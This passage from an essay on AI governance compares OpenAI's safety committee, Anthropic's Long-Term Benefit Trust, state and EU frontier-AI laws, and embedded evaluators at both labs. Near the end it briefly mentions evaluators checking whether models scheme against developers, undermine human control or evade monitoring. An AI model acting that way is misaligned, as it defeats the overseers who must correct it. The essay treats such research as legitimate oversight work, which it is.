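Clause 13 of the California memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation has not insisted on getting them. But staff borrowed from the company would still depend on it for their careers, so the committee would also need some people of its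 own.

### Decisions without public reasons

The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The state can use those meetings to ask about a disputed release, but the public learns nothing from them. As of September 2026, the company had not published its first annual report, which was due within weeks.

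OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains in detail why the company judged Astra, its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, safe enough to release, but it never mentions the committee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the members questioned the evidence closely or simply accepted it. The committee's part in the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra later that month is equally unclear. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called that decision "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part.

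The committee has good reason to keep some details secret, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard. But it could still publish the date of each review, the result, any conditions it imposed and whether members disagreed. Outsiders could then see whether it had ever refused a release that management wanted. Members who approved a release without objection would also risk more damage to their reputations if the model later caused harm.

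### Who could take OpenAI to court

California's attorney general can sue to enforce the memorandum, and both attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, this includes the committee failing to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The memorandum gives employees, customers and people whom a model might harm no right to enforce it, so they would have to rely on other laws or persuade an attorney general to act.

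Enforcement therefore depends on two elected officials. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But a state can gain from OpenAI's growth. California's memorandum opens with the company's jobs, its tax payments and an economic contribution of more than $1 billion a year, and its first clause keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. An attorney general who forced a long delay might face the same complaints about lost growth that the committee was supposed to withstand.

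A lawsuit might also come too late. The attorney general would have to learn of a dangerous release, gather evidence and persuade a judge that the directors had considered something other than the mission. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so F in the condition from the economics of promises is uncertain. A judge might order OpenAI to comply, but could not undo damage a model had already done.

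### The coalition's verdict and OpenAI's defence

In 2025 Not For Private Gain called the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal but weaker than the old structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business. It called the approval right over safety decisions the most important improvement. It said the rule to consider only the mission should also have covered other areas where profit might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

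Its 2026 review found OpenAI compliant, or presumably compliant, with most of the conditions. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant": considering only the mission when deciding safety issues, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The evidence of noncompliance with the first is indirect, since a company that prioritized safety could still have a serious accident. The concern about independence is easier to check. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and the company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's judgement.

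Before the restructuring, OpenAI promised that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It argues that a conventional company can raise the money OpenAI's research needs, while the Foundation keeps control and gains resources as the business grows. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had.

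OpenAI's written rules give it a good case. Its committee has a general right to block releases, which Anthropic's trust lacks, and the agreements with the states mean that OpenAI cannot remove its controls as freely as it could in 2024. The coalition's case is stronger on how the committee works in practice, because a veto restrains a company only if the people who hold it learn of a danger in time and are willing to refuse. OpenAI has published little evidence of either.

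### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a possible stock market listing but had not decided when to go ahead, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). CBS News reported that the company was valued at $852 billion in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

A listing would not by itself remove any of the committee's powers. The Foundation keeps the sole right to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can give up those shares. The company would need the Foundation's written approval to create other shares with a vote in electing directors. Outsiders cannot read the contract, however, so Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a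 listing.

Public shareholders would make those rights harder to use. Delaying a model could cut billions from the company's market value within hours, and directors who sit on both boards would have to face investors who had lost money. A listing could also help outsiders, since public companies generally have to disclose their material contracts. If OpenAI had to disclose the agreement between the Foundation and the company, the public could see whether a model needs the committee's approval before release or whether the committee must step in to stop it.

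## Anthropic's trust and its power to choose the board

Anthropic's main outside check is a trust that chooses most of the company's directors, who supervise the chief executive. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no committee with a general right to block a release. The law on public benefit corporations determines what the directors may consider when they make decisions.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

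Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

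The law does not set how much weight each interest should get. A decision meets the legal standard if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Suppose Anthropic's directors learn that a new model could help attackers break into hospital computers, and that waiting three months to release it would cost $3 billion. They could wait, because the law lets them consider the patients' interests. They could also release it, after reading the test results and concluding that hospitals would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. A court would probably accept either decision.

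When Anthropic described its new trust in 2023, it acknowledged that its status as a public benefit corporation gives directors "legal latitude" to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

Even shareholders must own a minimum stake before they can sue over the balance. The minimum is 2% of the shares in a private company, and the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth in a listed one. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. At the offering price of $83, about 24,000 shares are enough, while 2% of the company would have cost nearly $30 billion. Investors who worry about safety can now qualify, as can funds that think the directors are too cautious. The hospital's patients cannot use this provision unless they own enough shares.

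A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a board proposal and a majority of the shareholders' votes, as it does for most charter changes, unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, which started as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, had dropped the status by May 2024. Few people knew until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025.

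The stated benefit can change too. Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's charter and found that in 2021 the company promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have the present wording. The company wrote both versions, though the change looks harmless and the new wording arguably suits a safety-minded company better.

Little is known about how this legal status works under pressure at a company as large as Anthropic. ABC News names the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva among the few publicly traded public benefit corporations, all far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

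### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its first investment documents in 2021 and set up the present Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Most trusts serve particular people, such as a child who will inherit money. Anthropic's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post for a Harvard Law School forum, that this one is a *purpose trust*, whose trustees must pursue an aim instead. The trust shares the company's aim of combining profit with the mission and the interests of people the company affects, so the trustees do not have to put safety first. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, must consider only the mission when it decides safety questions.

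The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, and trustees have since elected their own successors by majority vote. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, give the board's nominating committee advance notice. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Most listed companies could not put an executive on such a committee, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

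Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, since they let the trustees regularly reassess one another. But they also mean that a trustee who annoys the other four could lose their seat within a year.

Only one of the original five trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, as a trustee in January, but by October he was no longer listed as one. Paul Christiano, one of the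 original five, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

Mowshowitz sees the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such a body may be adequate for choosing directors, which takes judgement of character and experience of large institutions, but it is less suited to noticing that the directors have accepted a weak safety argument. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need, and they could use this right to hire technical advisers. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

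### What the trust can and cannot decide

The trust holds one special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It needs all four seats for a majority, but Zinner notes that one of them carries an additional approval requirement.

Anthropic's prospectus states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees can advise, as they reportedly did before the release of Claude Mythos, and the company must consult them before amending its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also needs their approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on the dangers of competitors' models. Otherwise, they have no veto over a release.

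The trust also receives advance warning of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. A warning would give the trustees time to speak to their directors. But offering a model through Anthropic's own app is not obviously a transfer, so the trustees might get no formal notice of an ordinary launch.

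If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Because these shareholders have money in Anthropic, they have more reason to sue trustees for being too strict than for letting a profitable release go ahead.

### Slow appointments

In 2023 Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company chose to phase in this power because it thought that young businesses work best with simple governance and that checks matter more as a business's effect on society grows.

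The trust did not always appoint directors as soon as it was entitled to. Time magazine reported in May 2024 that the trust would be entitled to fill three of the five board seats by that November. By then it had filled one, with the software executive Jay Kreps, and it chose a second director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised the trust for being slow to replace departing trustees and fill a board seat.

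The board later grew to seven. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, giving the trust's directors a four-to-three majority. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, when loops described the board, so the trust's directors had held their majority for only weeks.

An empty board seat helps management because it can leave the board evenly split. Under the charter in force that October, the chief executive had an extra vote to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei could settle a dispute in his favour.

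Trustees have good reasons to take time over an appointment. Few people understand both AI and large companies, have no conflicts of interest and would be willing to oppose a successful chief executive. A poor choice could also do damage for years. But the trustees could have reduced the delay by keeping a list of vetted candidates.

### Five classes of shares

Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the company planned to give them extra voting power to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic now has five kinds of shares.

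| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
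| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so they can fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the Class F share. The company cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more stock, and they would keep it even after giving away most of their wealth.

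Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of Class F votes also count in favour, and it passes. Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided. These shareholders include the founders, who hold about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company.

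The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If only three were left, the share would still exist, and two of them would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

After the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Companies have used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win more than one annual election to replace most of the board. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it afterwards.

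Their control now lets the founders delay a model for safety without fearing that angry investors will vote them out. But investors can no longer intervene if the founders become reckless, though investors might not have used their power for that purpose.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic always intended that the trust could be changed without the trustees' consent. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could do this. The trustees could also agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors.

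Morley and colleagues defend the last route as a "failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees. They were Anthropic's lawyers, so they were defending their own work, but the problem they describe is real. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct a trust that had become incompetent or had started to pursue its members' private aims. Anthropic added that people rarely get a new institution right at the first attempt. The necessary majority was to rise as the company learned from experience and its technology became more powerful.

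However, shareholders could use the same power against trustees who were doing their job, so the size of the majority required matters a great deal. Anthropic did not announce it. Stein-Perlman got the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024 and set out the thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Holders of 85% of the votes could approve a change to the trust's powers. There was also a separate route, through the founders, the first-round (Series A) investors and the holders of other preferred shares. Under the 85% rule alone, any group with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked a change to the trust's powers.

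The rules had changed by October 2026. loops found no way in the charter to override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required its consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the agreement that set up the trust, which was not public.

As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. The employees' Class E shares give them votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Outside investors no longer seem able to remove the trust on their own, which is an improvement if the main danger is shareholders who want faster profits. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise, and the employees work for those two executives.

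The employees are therefore an important check. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may understand a technical danger better than the trustees do. But they also have a lot of money in the company, as OpenAI's staff did when they backed Sam Altman against his board. If a delay threatened that wealth, the founders might easily win their votes.

According to KSL, Anthropic's structure would still require the directors to follow the provisions on its public purpose if the trust were removed and the Class T share passed to someone who does not share the mission. But those provisions only require the directors to balance interests, which allows a wide range of decisions.

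### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose the chief executive decides on a Monday to release a powerful model that Friday, and all four of the trust's directors think the safeguards are too weak.

The directors first have to learn that there is a problem. For *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to leave the decision to the board. Executives can therefore proceed unless the directors step in. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both, and as committee members they are well placed to hear of a problem if staff report it to them.

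The directors then call a board meeting. Many companies' rules allow meetings with a day or two's notice, so they might meet on Wednesday. Delaware law gives a board authority over the company's business, and a majority can order the chief executive to hold the model back.

| Votes against release | Votes for release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trust directors | 3 other directors | The board blocks the release |
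| 3 trust directors, with the fourth seat empty | 3 other directors | The chief executive breaks the tie and releases the model |
| 3 trust directors | 3 other directors and 1 trust director | The release goes ahead |

The middle row assumes that Anthropic has kept the tie-breaking rule from its October charter. The trust's directors lose the vote if just one of them is absent or changes their mind. If they learn of the release only afterwards, they can still order the company to withdraw the model, because it runs on servers Anthropic controls. By then, however, attackers may have used it for several days.

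If the chief executive ignores the order, the same majority can dismiss him at once. He would remain a director, because the founders' votes elect him to the board. Staff might then threaten to leave, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board.

The trustees matter if the directors they chose will not act. They can remove a director quickly, but if they dismiss one of the four for supporting the release, the vote is three to three and the chief executive can break the tie. To block the release, they also need a replacement who is ready to serve. The last vacancy went unfilled for months, and after a delay like that the model would probably have been on sale for some time.

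If the founders wanted to overrule the four directors, they could not use their ordinary votes to dismiss the trust's directors. They would have to change the trust's powers with the employees' support. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, and a listed company usually needs several weeks to prepare the papers.

How long the block lasts depends on which document the founders and employees need to change. Under Delaware law, the board must propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, so the four directors could keep the block in place by refusing. A change to the trust agreement would not necessarily need the board's approval, so the founders and employees might win within a month or two, although they would also have to replace the directors to get the board's decision reversed.

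Even a six-week block has some value. Engineers could repair a safeguard in that time, and a fight over the trust would be hard to hide, so journalists, customers and regulators would learn of it. That publicity would further deter founders from overriding the trust, although those who expected to fall permanently behind a rival might go ahead anyway.

The scenario also depends on the directors' willingness to object. Frazier called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the same is true of the directors they choose. A director chosen for long business experience may hesitate to stop a launch that the company's own scientists consider safe. The trust has little influence once a dispute has begun, but when selecting directors it can choose people with technical knowledge and ask candidates what evidence would make them refuse a release.

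### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind tried to get legal protection after it was sold. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to create an ethics board, but never publicly named its members. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told staff in April 2021 that they were over.

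DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. Google owned the company, so DeepMind's directors and staff could not have separated it by a vote. DeepMind also needed Google's money and computers. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived a debt of £1.1 billion. The researchers could have threatened to resign, but they would have needed another organisation willing to pay for their work.

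Anthropic's founders made their arrangement at a much better time, writing the trust's predecessor into the documents for their first large investment. Later investors bought shares knowing they would not choose most of the board. Google, which had refused to give up control of its own laboratory, invested on those terms and holds shares with almost no votes.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, leads it. He can recommend that Google delay a model, and his reputation gives his advice weight. But Google DeepMind has no outside trust that chooses its leaders, and Alphabet can replace Hassabis if it disagrees with him.

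## Laws, inspectors and employees as outside enforcers

Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule its trust, and Alphabet can overrule the head of Google DeepMind. Outsiders can discourage them from doing so. In the condition K + pF > G − H, legislators set F, the penalty for a breach, while inspectors and employees raise p, the chance that someone finds out.

### What California and New York require

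California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a lab that reached the same abilities with less computing would be exempt from them.

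These developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. CalMatters notes that these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot read them.

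Under California's SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's attorney general enforces this. The law therefore makes the framework legally enforceable, but the developer can still rewrite it. The developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can loosen a rule before explaining why.

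A lab can also choose which of its promises go into the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A breach of that policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the law.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. Another analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

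New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was also weakened before it became final. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version omits the ban on deployment. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

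New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules without waiting for the legislature. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that this office will enforce some provisions and the state's attorney general will enforce others. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file certain disclosures.

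Neither law lets an official stop a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, its revenue equals the maximum SB 53 fine after about eight minutes and New York's $3 million fine after about 24.

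In the earlier example, a lab stood to gain $300 million by releasing a dangerous model after a rival's launch. Even if the state were certain to catch the lab, a single $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. An attorney general might count each skipped test as a separate violation, but would need to prove about 300 of them to offset the gain.

A breach can cost a lab more than the fine. A lawsuit would make the facts public, and customers in cautious industries such as banking might leave. Shareholders in a listed company could also claim that it had misled them about its safeguards, and their losses would depend on how far the share price fell. These costs are much harder to predict than a fine and could be small if the breach looked like a technicality.

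### Europe's larger fines and its power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

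A maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, that is about $2 billion, which would deter the lab in the worked example if it thought the chance of paying was above 15%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and large cases can take years, so an executive may expect the company to pay much less.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. This is the strongest formal power to stop a frontier model in any of the three laws. It falls short of an enforced default because a developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval. A lab that withdrew a model from Europe could also keep selling it in the United States and using it for its own research.

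A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and go ahead only if a model stays within that limit. Each company sets its own limit, although the AI Office can question it.

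| Law | Must a lab follow its own framework? | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Can they halt a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Department of Financial Services and state attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it signed the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | They can have a model restricted or withdrawn, within the EU |

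The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more influence over OpenAI than these state laws give them, because they negotiated separate agreements during its restructuring.

### A request with no law behind it

In June 2026, government officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to some users before others. No US law required OpenAI to get approval for the launch, but a lab that refuses such a request could hurt its chances of getting government contracts, permits for data centres and favourable treatment in future legislation.

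Officials can make an informal request within days of learning about a danger, whereas a new law takes years. A staggered release also gives security teams time to fix weaknesses before most attackers have the model. But officials can make these requests without publishing a standard, and the company has no formal way to appeal. They could also use their influence to favour a rival or to hurry a model they wanted for the military. The next administration might not make such requests.

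### Stopping powers before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This is an enforced default, so an understaffed or undecided regulator would delay the launch. A slow regulator could hold up harmless models for months, and companies would press Congress to give it deadlines or weaken its powers.

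The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government could impose those limits before a dangerous model was finished. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would make a lab take more of the harm it causes into account, and so raise H as well as F.

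The SAFE AI Act is the furthest from taking effect. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

Fines matter only if someone discovers the breach. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors for nearly a year before the company noticed, and a regulator could not have learned this from its published framework.

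On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, desks in the office and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

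METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

These are much better terms than METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely. They had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

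The October terms did not apply to METR's November assessment. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, and the redactions took out most of METR's best evidence. We will therefore know whether the narrower categories in the October terms are useful only when METR uses them to publish something that Anthropic would rather keep private.

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should not depend financially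 on the company they evaluate. A firm of Accenture's size is unlikely to depend on one client, but the managers running the project may still want Anthropic to renew it.

METR avoids that problem by refusing payment, but critics doubt its independence for other reasons. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

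Gyges wrote a month before the October terms, which removed the veto on publication and so answer part of the complaint. METR has also published findings that Anthropic disputed, so the social ties have not kept it quiet. But the last objection still holds, because Anthropic owns the laptops and controls the building, and could end METR's access in an afternoon. It would then have to explain why it had broken a public commitment, which would hurt it, but probably less than losing the lead to a rival.

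### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have employee-like access to OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Their access is much more limited than Altman suggested.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

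Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect models doing so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has.

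Goodfire, which examines the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but this agreement does less than the other three to help outsiders catch a broken promise.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
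|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
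| What the evaluators can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affected the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The rules about employees may matter most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who suspects that a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to speak on those terms. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

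Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

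*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September also include a period for fixing findings before they are made public. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company has broken its own rules, because publicity is then the main penalty.

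Apollo's and Transluce's agreements also end after four months or six weeks unless someone extends them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A stronger arrangement would continue until someone outside the company agreed to end it.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes about access. This gives the committee a source of information other than management. The evaluators at both companies can persuade, publish and complain, but none can veto a release, so their findings can stop one only if someone with that power acts on them.

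### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem months before an inspector could find it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer cannot use a contract or company rule to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it cannot punish them for doing so. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that employees who suffer retaliation can sue. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

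SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to see a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 helps that engineer indirectly, because it made breaking a published framework illegal. But the general law might not protect an engineer who reports a decision that is reckless but breaks no law or framework.

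Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, although labs use many contractors to test and rate models. The bill also does not protect employees who report to journalists. It would not have protected an employee who told the New York Times about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

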